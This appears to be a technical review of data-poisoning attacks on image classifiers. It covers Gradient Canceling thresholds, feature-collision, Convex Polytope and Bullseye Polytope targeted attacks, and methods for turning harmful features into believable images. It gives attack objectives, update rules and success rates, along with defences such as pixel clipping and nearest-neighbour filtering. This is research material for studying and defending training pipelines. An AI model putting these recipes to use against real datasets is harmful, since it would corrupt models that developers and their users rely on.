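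τ(2) is a better rule of thumb, since GC did at least 92% of the edit's damage at that amount in every model. The evidence is thin, however, because τ(2) lies between 0.98 and 1.29 for four of the five models, so the tests at τ(2) and at 100% used similar amounts of poison. The two amounts differ widely only for the fully connected network, where the drop was 12.05 points at 100% and 19.05 points at 248%.

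The experiment with TGDA's targets also shows that τ(2) is not a true minimum for ten classes. TGDA's poison produced the logistic regression parameters at a fraction of 100%, which is below their τ(2) of 2.33 (233%) but above their τ(10) of about 0.59 (59%). If that model had converged, suitable poison existed at 100%, because TGDA had already found it. GC still lowered accuracy by only 5.53 points instead of 8.97, so its search failed to find such poison.

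### What the residual gradient reveals

The residual, the part of the clean gradient that the poison does not cancel, is a more direct test of whether poison can produce a target than accuracy after retraining. Lu and colleagues fixed the poisoning fraction at 100%, generated MNIST targets with different values of ε_w, and tracked the residual while GC ran. For targets with τ(2) above 1, the residual levelled off above zero. They then kept the targets fixed and varied the amount of poison. The residual again levelled off above zero when the fraction was below τ(2), and the further below it was, the larger the final residual.

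The theory predicts this pattern below τ(*c*), where the poison cannot fully offset the clean data's pull towards lower confidence. If *Q* is the target's matrix of weights in the last layer, the length of the residual *r* must satisfy

$$\|r\|\;\ge\;\frac{W\!\big((c-1)/e\big)\,\big[\tau(c)-\varepsilon_d\big]}{\|Q\|}$$

where *W* is Lambert's function, as in the formula for τ(*c*). No choice of images can bring the residual below this value, and the value grows in proportion to the missing poison.

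Lu and colleagues read their curves as confirming the theory, but for ten classes the curves confirm it only in part. At a fraction of 100%, the proof rules out a target only if τ(10) exceeds 1, which corresponds to a τ(2) above about 3.95. For a target with τ(2) between 1 and about 3.95, a residual may instead stay above zero because the poison cannot satisfy the remaining gradient equations, or because the poisoned images became stuck in a local minimum.

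### Large losses without reaching the target

With 10% poison, logistic regression lost 63.83 points of accuracy, 90% of the loss caused by the direct edit. That amount of poison is less than a tenth of τ(2) and about a third of 0.29, the proven minimum for reaching the target. It can offset at most 34% of the clean data's pull away from the target's confidence, so training cannot have ended at the target, even though the retrained model was almost as inaccurate.

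One likely reason is that the retrained model makes most of the target's mistakes with smaller weights, which take less poison to produce. Lu and colleagues do not report the retrained parameters, so this is a conjecture, but their full results for halved targets support it.

| Model | Direct edit | τ(2), halved target | GC, 3% | GC, 10% | GC, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.87 | 0.54 | 44.11 | 67.22 | 79.55 |
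| Fully connected network | 20.03 | 1.41 | 9.29 | 11.01 | 15.33 |
| CNN | 24.78 | 0.42 | 12.03 | 21.55 | 24.56 |

The halved target was more damaging in all nine cases, although the damage to the CNN grew by less than a point at 100% because GC had already come close to the edit. The threshold of the fully connected network fell only from 2.48 to 1.41, which is odd because halving the weights and biases of the last layer should at least halve it. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this.

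At 100% poison, logistic regression lost 79.55 points of accuracy, almost nine more than with the direct edit. That left it at 12.80%, little better than guessing among ten digits. The halved target makes the same predictions as the original one, so a model that had reached it would have lost 70.87 points. Training must have ended at different parameters, even though the poisoning fraction was well above both thresholds.

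Poisoned data could do more damage than GradPC, because GradPC does not always find the most harmful parameters. An unlimited direct edit could still do at least as much damage as any poison, because it could set the parameters to whatever values poisoned training would have produced.

### The cost of valid pixels

All of these GC results depend on poisoned images with unrestricted pixel values. An ordinary image file cannot store values outside the normal range, and a developer could remove them with one line of code. Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST attacks with the poisoned pixels clipped to the range of the clean images.

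| Model | 3%, unrestricted | 3%, clipped | 10%, unrestricted | 10%, clipped | 100%, unrestricted | 100%, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 | 63.83 | 26.77 | 67.01 | 28.99 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 9.77 | 5.10 | 12.05 | 6.53 |
| CNN | 9.55 | 5.87 | 20.10 | 12.50 | 23.80 | 13.32 |

(For logistic regression at 3%, this comparison gives 22.79 where the main results give 22.97.)

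Clipping the poisoned images to valid pixel values removed between 38% and 58% of the damage, and adding more poison did not make up for it. Raising the amount of poison from 10% to 100% of the clean data increased the accuracy loss by only about two percentage points for logistic regression and by less than one for the CNN. With one poisoned image for every clean one, the clipped attack caused between 33% and 54% of the accuracy loss that the direct edit caused across the three models.

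The clipped attack still did more damage than TGDA and gradient matching in every MNIST setting, though its lead was sometimes narrow. At 3%, the fully connected network lost 3.25 points under clipped GC and 2.82 under gradient matching. On the CNN at 3%, clipped GC did about five times as much damage as TGDA. The clipped poison also survived outlier filters better.

These figures may understate what an attack can achieve with valid pixel values. The tables list the attack as GC "with clipped output", which suggests that the pixels were clipped after the optimisation, although the algorithm includes a projection in every round. If so, the clipped images no longer cancelled the gradient as intended, and an attack that kept pixels in range throughout might find better ones. The valid pixel range is still a mild restriction, since an image of random grey dots satisfies it. Lu and colleagues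 give no clipped results for ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss on those networks would remain with clipping.

By contrast, replacing clean images with poison instead of only adding poison made almost no difference for the other two MNIST models, as with the CNN. The drop rose from 22.97 to 23.10 points for logistic regression and from 6.10 to 6.35 for the fully connected network. Removing a random 3% of the images may gain the attacker little because those images contribute little to the average clean gradient that the poison has to cancel.

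### Later attacks

More recent attacks again follow gradients through the training run, and researchers claim a tenfold improvement on CIFAR-10 over earlier attacks on deep networks. The baseline for that claim must be much weaker than GC's 13.73-point result with unrestricted pixels, since ten times that result would exceed ResNet-18's entire accuracy. It may come from an attack limited to valid images.

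*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) uses a different attack on MNIST networks with ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input. One version chooses which examples the network sees first, without changing the images or labels. This lowered accuracy, but the network continued to learn. Another version adds images constructed to produce harmful gradients. With these images, accuracy was sometimes still substantially lower after five epochs, but in other cases it recovered sharply at the third epoch and ended near the clean level. These drops in accuracy are not comparable with GC's, because Lu and colleagues retrained to convergence rather than for five epochs.

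The end-to-end tests of GC also leave out transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image classifiers. Lu's 2025 thesis includes vision transformers, but only as pretrained feature extractors.

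## How can poisoned features change one chosen prediction?

Many developers use transfer learning. They download a feature extractor that someone else trained on a large dataset, keep its parameters fixed, and train only a new linear head on their own images. An attacker who has the same extractor can compute any image's feature vector in advance and design poisoned images whose features will change the head in a particular way. Several targeted attacks use this to change the prediction on one test image, the target image, while leaving all labels correct.

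### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the simplest of these attacks. Suppose the attacker wants a model to label a particular photograph of a fish, *t*, as a dog. The attacker starts with a photograph of a dog, *b*, and looks for an image that resembles *b* but has almost the same features as *t*:

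$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here *f(x)* is the feature vector of image *x*, and β sets how closely the poisoned image must resemble the dog. The search begins at *b* and alternates between two steps:

$$\text{forward:}\quad \hat{x}_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\,\nabla_x\|f(x_{i-1})-f(t)\|^2$$

$$\text{backward:}\quad x_i=\frac{\hat{x}_i+\lambda\beta\,b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The forward step changes the pixels so that the image's features move towards those of the fish. The backward step takes a weighted average of the new image and the original dog image, which pulls the pixels back towards the dog. A person labelling the result should still call it a dog.

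Suppose there are only two features, so that each image is a point in the plane. The clean dogs lie at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), the clean fish lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the head separates them with a vertical line through the origin. The target fish lies at (1, 3), on the fish side of the line, so it is labeled correctly. The attacker now adds a poisoned dog at (1, 2.9). Training has to put this point on the dogs' side, so the line tilts, for example to the line through (0, −1) and (2, 3). All four clean images are still on the correct sides, but the target fish is now on the dogs' side. A line could also pass between the poison and the target, but training usually leaves a wider gap between the line and the nearest training points. The attack is certain to work if the poison is closer to the target than to the new boundary.

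Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet. They kept the feature extractor fixed and trained a head on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 target images they tried, each in a separate experiment. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, but test accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker. The head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit the poisoned image without misclassifying any clean training image. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

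### Why retraining the extractor undoes the collision

In one experiment, an attacker tried to make a small CIFAR-10 classifier label an airplane as a frog, using a single poisoned image of a frog. The attack failed when all the layers were retrained. Before retraining, the poisoned frog and the target airplane had nearly the same features. Afterwards, the poisoned frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, the airplane's were still close to those of other airplanes, and the decision boundary had barely moved.

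The collision depends on a flaw in the extractor, which gives a picture of a frog the features of an airplane. A fixed extractor keeps this flaw, because training on the poison changes only the head. If the extractor's layers can also change, training on that picture with the label "frog" corrects the flaw.

The attack needed three additions to overcome this: about 50 poisoned images (0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set), a different base image for each, and a faint copy of the target (30% opacity) blended into every one. This made it hard for the network to learn features that separated the target from all the poisoned images, and it often moved the target into the wrong class along with them. About 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. For airplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes that the clean network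 classified least confidently.

Even here, the network started from parameters already trained on clean data. A developer who starts from random parameters produces a feature extractor the attacker has never seen. Huang and colleagues describe MetaPoison, which simulates training steps instead of matching features, as the first clean-label attack to succeed in that setting.

### Surrounding the target image

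An attacker who does not know the developer's extractor can craft the poison on several substitute networks. Feature collision tends to fail against an unknown extractor, because two images with the same features in one network may have quite different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space instead of making each one match the target's features.

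In the two-dimensional drawing, the attacker might place three poisoned dogs at the corners of a triangle that contains the target fish. Any straight line that puts all three corners on the dogs' side also puts the whole triangle, including the fish, on that side. The same holds with more features and more classes, because the region that a linear head assigns to one class is convex. If that region contains all the poisoned feature vectors, it also contains every weighted average of them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target is not such an average, some linear classifier gives the poisons their label but not the target.

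With *k* poisoned images *p*<sub>j</sub> and *m* substitute extractors *f*<sub>i</sub>, the attack solves

$$\min_{p,\,c}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2},\qquad c_{ij}\ge0,\quad\sum_{j}c_{ij}=1$$

while keeping each pixel close to its original value. The weights *c* can differ between networks, so the target may lie in a different part of the polytope in each.

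Zhu and colleagues trained the extractors on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and then trained only the head on 500 others, five of which were poisoned images of ships. Each attack targeted one image of a frog. The attacker used 18 substitute networks of six designs. The developer's network had one of these designs or one of two others, and the attacker never knew its parameters. Over 50 target frogs, Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight networks. Feature collision, also with five poisoned images, did not exceed a 50% success rate against any of them.

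When the developer trained the extractor as well, surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded it in several layers at once, which raised the success rate above 60% for networks with designs the attacker had used. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from those designs.

### Putting the target at the centre

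Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) designed *Bullseye Polytope* to fix a weakness in Convex Polytope. Once the target is inside the polytope, the loss is zero and nothing pushes the target further in. If the poisons are at (0, 4), (2, 2) and (−1, 1), for example, a target at (1, 3) is exactly halfway between the first two. The loss is zero, but a slight shift of the points in another network could leave the target outside the triangle.

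Bullseye Polytope fixes all the weights at 1/*k*, so the loss is zero only when the average of the poisoned feature vectors equals the target's feature vector. Poisons at (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 2) satisfy this for a target at (1, 3). The attack is also much faster because it no longer has to search for the weights. Bullseye Polytope constrains only the average of the poisoned images' features, while feature collision with several images draws every image towards the target, so the two methods are different, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues had claimed.

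Aghakhani and colleagues used the same 500 training images and the same eight networks. With a fixed extractor and equal numbers of optimisation steps, the results were:

| Poisoned images | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 51.25% | 57.75% |

Crafting ten poisoned images took 603 minutes with Convex Polytope and 7 minutes with Bullseye Polytope. Bullseye Polytope's gain in success rate over Convex Polytope was larger when the developer trained all the layers, at 18 percentage points on average. The gain rose to 27 points when the attacker averaged the features over three random variations of each substitute network.

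To check that centring was responsible, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on unfamiliar designs. But the advantage nearly vanished when the substitute networks and the developer's extractor shared no training images, and both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

Poisoned ship images that surround a frog image in feature space have frogs as neighbours, so the developer can use their neighbours to find them. One filter removes a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours in feature space. With *k* = 10, this filter removed nearly all of the five poisoned images and about 21 clean ones, and the Bullseye Polytope attack stopped working. Ten poisoned images required a larger *k*, because poisoned images can be one another's neighbours.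 The filter is likely to fail when the poisoned images outnumber the training images of the target's true class.

### The same attacks under common conditions

These success rates come from different networks, training methods and limits on how much the pixels could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original experiments, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each. The feature collision experiment used 50 poisoned images and trained all the layers, while the Convex Polytope experiment used five and trained only the head.

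| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Standard optimiser and data augmentation | 51% | 12% |
| Developer uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% (already used it) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Poison crafted on a different design of network | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

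(For Convex Polytope in the second row, the main text of the study gives 19% instead of 12%.)

Each attack was fragile in a different way. Feature collision depended heavily on large pixel changes, which sometimes made the poisoned image unrecognisable. The drop for flipped targets matters for physical objects, because a camera will rarely capture an object exactly as it appears in the attacker's photograph. Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this problem by centring the poison on the average features of several views of a car. Using five views instead of one raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, while the number of poisoned images stayed at five.

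When 1% of the training set was poisoned, the success rate of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26% as the set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. Which attack performs better at the same percentage can therefore depend on the size of the training set.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with random target images and changes of at most 8 levels per pixel. For CIFAR-10, the attacker supplied 25 of 2,500 images when the extractor was fixed and 500 of 50,000 when training started from scratch. For TinyImageNet, the attacker supplied 250 images in both cases. "Known" means that the attacker had the developer's exact extractor, and "unknown" means that the developer used a different design. The last row shows gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues' attack, which aligns training gradients.

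| Attack | CIFAR-10, fixed, known | CIFAR-10, fixed, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, fixed, known | TinyImageNet, fixed, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

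An appendix to the paper gives different figures for the first column, 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope, but Bullseye Polytope is far ahead in either case. With an unknown extractor, its lead on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much. Aghakhani and colleagues added a test on a ResNet-18 with the same design as the attacker's but different parameters, and the success rate fell from 85% to 10%. The benchmark gives the attacker only one network, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues used up to 18 in their own experiments, so poisons seem to need many substitute networks to transfer well.

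Bullseye Polytope's 44% on TinyImageNet is surprising because the attack was designed for pretrained extractors. Each figure in that column comes from only 25 trials, so the gap between Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching could be due to chance.

### What an average success rate hides

All these figures are averages over many target images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual images in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They took 100 airplanes from the CIFAR-10 test set and used gradient matching, with 1% of the training data poisoned, to try to get each airplane classified as each of the nine wrong classes. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations of image and wrong class. The average success rate was 79%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack worked on all eight networks for 59% of the combinations, and less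 than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

Xu and colleagues predict which images are hard to attack from clean training alone. They train *M* networks from different random parameters for *N* epochs each and record how often the prediction is correct:

$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(t)=y_t\}$$

In this formula, *f*<sub>m,n</sub>*(t)* is the label that network *m* gives the target image after epoch *n*, and *y*<sub>t</sub> is the correct label. An image that the networks classify correctly from early in training onward has an ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) near one. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 networks and 40 epochs.

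Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, in 72,000 runs. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on high-EPA images and 94% on low-EPA ones. The gap was similar when they re-ran the older attacks with a fixed extractor. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA images and 28% of low-EPA ones, and Bullseye Polytope on 50% and 95%. The benchmark's averages for these two attacks, 22% and 85%, fall within these ranges.

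Clean networks already misclassify many low-EPA images, but this explains at most part of the gap. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, the clean network gave the label the attacker wanted, and the 72,000 runs include these combinations. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues chose lower-EPA airplanes that the trained clean network classified correctly with over 98% confidence. Attacks meant to get them classified as birds still succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 47% for high-EPA airplanes. The clean network's final confidence is therefore a poor guide to how easy an image is to attack.

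On ten hard (high-EPA) images, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. The gap between easy and hard images widened with less poison. For dogs, success rates at 1% poison were 99% on low-EPA images and 96% on high-EPA images, but at 0.1% they fell to 66% and 26%, respectively.

EPA is better at identifying extreme cases than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, EPA did not predict success consistently, and the images with the lowest EPA were sometimes the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few images per class to learn stable predictions.

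They recommend testing attacks on the hardest images. This measures an attack's strength well, and it matters to an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified. The easiest images are a greater concern for developers, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick those.

### Why one prediction takes so little poison

Parameters that misclassify only one unseen image can fit the clean training data almost perfectly, because the image is not in the training set and no clean example directly counteracts the change. The poison therefore has only a small gradient from the clean data to cancel. That gradient is much larger for parameters that lower overall accuracy, since they fit the clean data badly.

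Xu and colleagues took a clean ResNet-18 and moved its parameters along the gradient that favours the wrong label, just far enough to change the prediction on one target image. They then calculated τ(10), Lu and colleagues' lower bound on the poisoning fraction for ten classes. For the easiest and hardest wrong labels in each CIFAR-10 class, the average bound was between 0.04% and 0.34%. For the parameters that Lu and colleagues used to lower a ResNet-18's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, the bound is 33%, about a hundred times the highest of these averages.

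These are only lower bounds, but targeted attacks do succeed with very little poison. In the experiment with dogs and fish, one poisoned image among 1,801 was enough.

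## Can harmful features be turned back into believable images?

Targeted attacks such as feature collision imitate the features of a real photograph, so the attacker knows that at least one image produces them. An indiscriminate attack on a linear head instead needs feature vectors whose gradients cancel the clean gradient, and there may be no image with those features.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested how much this limits an attacker. In their setting, the developer trains only a linear head on top of a trustworthy, frozen extractor. The attacker knows the extractor and the clean training data, and can add images to that data.

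When the feature extractor is frozen, the head is a multi-class logistic regression on fixed feature vectors, so its loss is convex, unlike the loss in end-to-end training. If the poison cancels the gradient at the target head, no other head has a lower loss on the combined clean and poisoned data.

### Two frozen extractors

Both main extractors are trained with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. Training makes the features of two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, more similar to each other than to the features of different images.

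- The CIFAR-10 extractor is a ResNet-18 with 512 features. Lu and colleagues trained it on the CIFAR-10 images with a contrastive method called SimCLR, then trained the head on the same images with their labels. Clean accuracy was 89.71%.
- The ImageNet extractor is a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, trained on ImageNet with a method called MoCo v3. The head's training data was again CIFAR-10, with each image enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side. Clean accuracy was 93.03%.

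Lu and colleagues call the first case fine-tuning and the second transfer learning, although the extractor stays frozen in both. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning fraction of 3% means 1,500 poisoned images.

### From a harmful head to poisoned images

Gradient Canceling (GC) can search for poisoned images directly by following the gradient through the frozen extractor to the pixels. This works well when the pixels are unrestricted, but badly when the images must also resemble clean ones. Lu and colleagues therefore split the attack into three stages:

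1. **Corrupt the head.** One step of gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC) turns the clean head into a harmful target head.
2. **Find the features.** GC treats the clean images' feature vectors as the training data. It adjusts a set of poisoned feature vectors until their gradient cancels the clean gradient at the target head.
3. **Find the images.** The attacker looks for ordinary-looking images that produce those features.

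Let *Z* be the poisoned feature vectors, *P* the poisoned images, *f(P)* the features that the extractor computes from them, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the clean images from which they start. The last two stages come from splitting one objective:

$$\min_{P,\,Z}\;\underbrace{\tfrac12\big\|g(C)+\varepsilon_d\,g(Z)\big\|^2}_{\text{cancel the gradient}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big\|f(P)-Z\big\|^2}_{\text{match the features}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big\|P-P_0\big\|^2}_{\text{resemble clean images}}$$

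Here *g* is the gradient with respect to the head's weights, evaluated at the target head. A real attack requires *f(P)* to equal *Z* exactly, but the objective only penalises the difference between them, so the attacker can work on the features and the images separately.

The attacker could alternate between adjusting *Z* with *P* fixed and adjusting *P* with *Z* fixed. If no image had features close to one of the feature vectors, the next round could move that vector towards features that images do produce. But Lu and colleagues ran only one round. They used GC to choose the feature vectors without checking whether any image could produce them, and the vectors stayed fixed during the search for images.

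### Decoder inversion

One approach is to train a decoder, a network that takes a feature vector and outputs an image. Lu and colleagues trained one to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from features computed by a frozen extractor, but the reconstructions lacked detail.

They suggest that contrastive learning may not produce good features for reconstruction. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) later provided supporting evidence by comparing two families of image encoders that differ only in their training objective. Encoders whose training included image-based tasks kept far more information about the image than those trained only contrastively.

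Lu and colleagues got very good reconstructions once they added skip connections, which pass the outputs of the extractor's earlier layers straight to the decoder. A poisoned feature vector has no such outputs because it does not come from an image, so the attacker has to take them from the clean image where GC started. The decoder then receives harmful final features along with the clean image's intermediate features, and its output mostly follows the clean image. The resulting images looked normal, but the squared distance between their features and the intended ones was still about 150.

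How well a decoder reconstructs clean images therefore doesn't reliably show how useful it is for this attack. A decoder with skip connections can reproduce an image while making little use of the final features. If a decoder without them produces blurry reconstructions, that isn't necessarily a problem, because the attacker needs only a believable image with the right features, not any particular picture. However, the decoder was not trained to produce images with the right features.

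### Feature matching

Feature matching, the other method, changes the pixels directly and needs no decoder. It minimizes the last two terms of the objective by the same alternating steps as feature collision, but matches a poisoned feature vector instead of the target photograph's features. Lu and colleagues used 2,000 of these steps.

The similarity weight β sets how strongly the attack holds each image to its starting point. Suppose that moving the pixels one unit in some direction moves the features by *s* units, and that the desired features lie exactly in that direction. With γ = 1, as in the experiments, the search covers the following fraction of the distance:

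$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\beta}$$

For *s* = 0.5, this is 50% at β = 0.25 and 83% at β = 0.05. A smaller β brings the features closer to the intended ones but allows larger changes to the image.

The choice of starting image also matters, because by the end of the feature search a poisoned vector may be far from the features of the clean image it started from. Lu and colleagues therefore compare each poisoned vector with the features of every clean training image and start from the image whose features are closest. This made the image search much faster and produced a better match.

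It also means that each poisoned image takes the label of its new starting image, which may differ from the label that GC used when it computed the feature vector. Suppose the target head gives a vector a probability of 0.3 for "cat". With the label "cat", the vector contributes −0.7 times itself to the gradient for the "cat" weights. With the label "dog", it contributes +0.3 times itself, in the opposite direction. Even an image with exactly the right features might then not help cancel the clean gradient. This may account for some of the lost damage, but Lu and colleagues do not report how often labels changed.

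### Where the damage is lost

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points at 3% poison. Figures in brackets show the drop after the developer removes images with abnormally large pixel values.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit of the head | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Inserted feature vectors | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| GC, unrestricted images | 29.54 | 39.35 |
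| GC, restricted images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 21.53 (7.21) |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.44 | 33.45 (6.65) |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | not reported |

(The inserted vectors had their own target head, which lowered accuracy by 36.71 points for the CIFAR-10 extractor. This is why they could slightly exceed the direct edit in the first row.)

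An attacker who can insert feature vectors needs only 3% poison to do essentially all the damage of a direct edit, but the MNIST targets in the end-to-end experiments provably required at least 25%. Lu and colleagues do not give the thresholds for the target heads in the feature-insertion experiments. Those thresholds may be much lower, or training may have ended at a less confident head that makes the same mistakes.

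The extractor alone does not prevent the damage either, because some sets of images do produce sufficiently harmful features. With unrestricted pixels and the CIFAR-10 extractor, GC did most of the direct edit's damage at 3% poison and nearly all of it at 10%, where accuracy fell by 36.06 points. At 3%, however, the poisoned images had pixel values about 100 times larger than normal for the CIFAR-10 extractor and 290 times larger for the ImageNet one.

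Almost all of the damage disappears when the images have to be believable. The restricted version of GC clips pixels to the normal range and penalises distance from the clean images. Lu and colleagues applied both restrictions at once, so the results do not show how much each one reduces the damage.

They conclude that believable poison is much harder to make for a frozen extractor than for a network trained end to end, because the restrictions weakened the attack by 27 points here but only about 10 in their earlier work. The comparison is uneven, however, because the earlier tests used MNIST and only clipped the pixels, while these used CIFAR-10 and added the similarity penalty.

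Splitting the problem into stages helped. With the CIFAR-10 extractor, feature matching at β = 0.25 did two and a half times as much damage as restricted GC while keeping pixel values in the normal range. Lowering β to 0.05 increased the accuracy drop to 14.37 points, but pixel values then reached about 5.5 times the normal range, and the noise was easy to see.

Feature matching did more damage with more poison, but still less than inserted features did. With one poisoned image for every clean one, feature matching at β = 0.25 lowered the CIFAR-10 extractor's accuracy by 20.54 points, a little more than half the drop that inserted features caused with 3% poison.

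### A few abnormal images

Feature matching lowered accuracy far more with the ImageNet extractor, by 21.53 points at β = 0.25, but about two thirds of that drop came from 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images, which had abnormally large pixel values. When Lu and colleagues removed those images, the drop fell to 7.21 points.

At β = 0.1, removing 274 images reduced the drop from 33.45 to 6.65 points. The weaker similarity penalty made the attack stronger against a developer who checks nothing, but slightly weaker against one who checks pixel values.

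Lu and colleagues find that transfer learning is generally more vulnerable than training the head on the extractor's own data. There is little evidence that this holds for believable images. With either extractor, feature matching does about 17% as much damage as the direct edit once the abnormal images are removed. The two cases also differ in the network, the number of features and the image size, so any difference between them may not come from the change of dataset.

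### Other extractors and other tasks

Lu and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, and with the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. They also tried two more datasets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. PatchCamelyon contains images of lymph node tissue, and the head must classify each by whether it shows cancer that has spread.

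The table gives accuracy drops at 3% poison. Feature matching uses β = 0.25, with abnormal images removed.

| Extractor and task | Clean accuracy | Direct edit | Inserted features | GC, unrestricted | GC, restricted | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 46.53 | 46.51 | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP encoder, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 44.55 | 42.99 | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
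| ImageNet ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 38.51 | 37.99 | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 50.13 | 50.00 | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The same pattern holds in every row, across different network designs and training methods. When the poisoned images had to be believable, even using one for every clean image lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by only 19.27 points.

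Believable poisoned images did the most damage on PatchCamelyon, where feature matching reduced accuracy to about 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two classes. Lu and colleagues suggest that tissue images are more vulnerable because they are very different from the photographs in ImageNet. The task also had only 5,000 training images and far fewer classes than the others, and either could have contributed.

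### When every training image is altered

A frozen extractor also weakens unlearnable examples, which an owner creates by altering a whole dataset to protect it. Lu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise (EMN), which adds a faint pattern to each image to make it easier to fit. A network that can get a low training loss from the patterns tends to learn little about what the pictures show, so it performs badly on clean images, which lack the patterns.

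The table gives the accuracy drops. Lu and colleagues took the first row from the original work on EMN.

| How the developer trains | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random parameters | 74.84 | 75.53 |
| Whole network, from the pretrained extractor | 26.43 | 29.04 |
| Head only, with the extractor frozen | 7.55 | 7.88 |

With a frozen extractor, altering every training image did only slightly more damage than feature matching did with 3% poison, so too little poison cannot explain the limited damage. A network trained from scratch can learn features that detect the added patterns, but with a frozen extractor, the patterns can affect the head only through features that already respond to them.

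The early layers appear to matter most. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with EMN noise. Accuracy on clean images was 18.47% when they trained from scratch. It rose to 43.15% when they froze the last two of the network's four blocks at pretrained values, and to 64.93% when they froze the first two instead. They argue that pretrained early layers respond to natural image content and filter out noise that does not resemble it.

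However, this weakness may be limited to particular kinds of noise. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that EMN works poorly on pretrained networks. A pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with EMN, compared with 84.10% for clean data. Their own method, BAIT, creates noise that pushes images towards wrong labels even after several simulated training steps on the correct ones. It reduced accuracy to 14.40% while changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.

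In these tests, Wang and colleagues froze at most two blocks of the extractor and Li and colleagues left every layer trainable, so neither study froze the whole extractor. Still, BAIT's success shows that one method's failure on pretrained networks is weak evidence that all such methods must fail.

### Why adversarial examples do not make inversion easy

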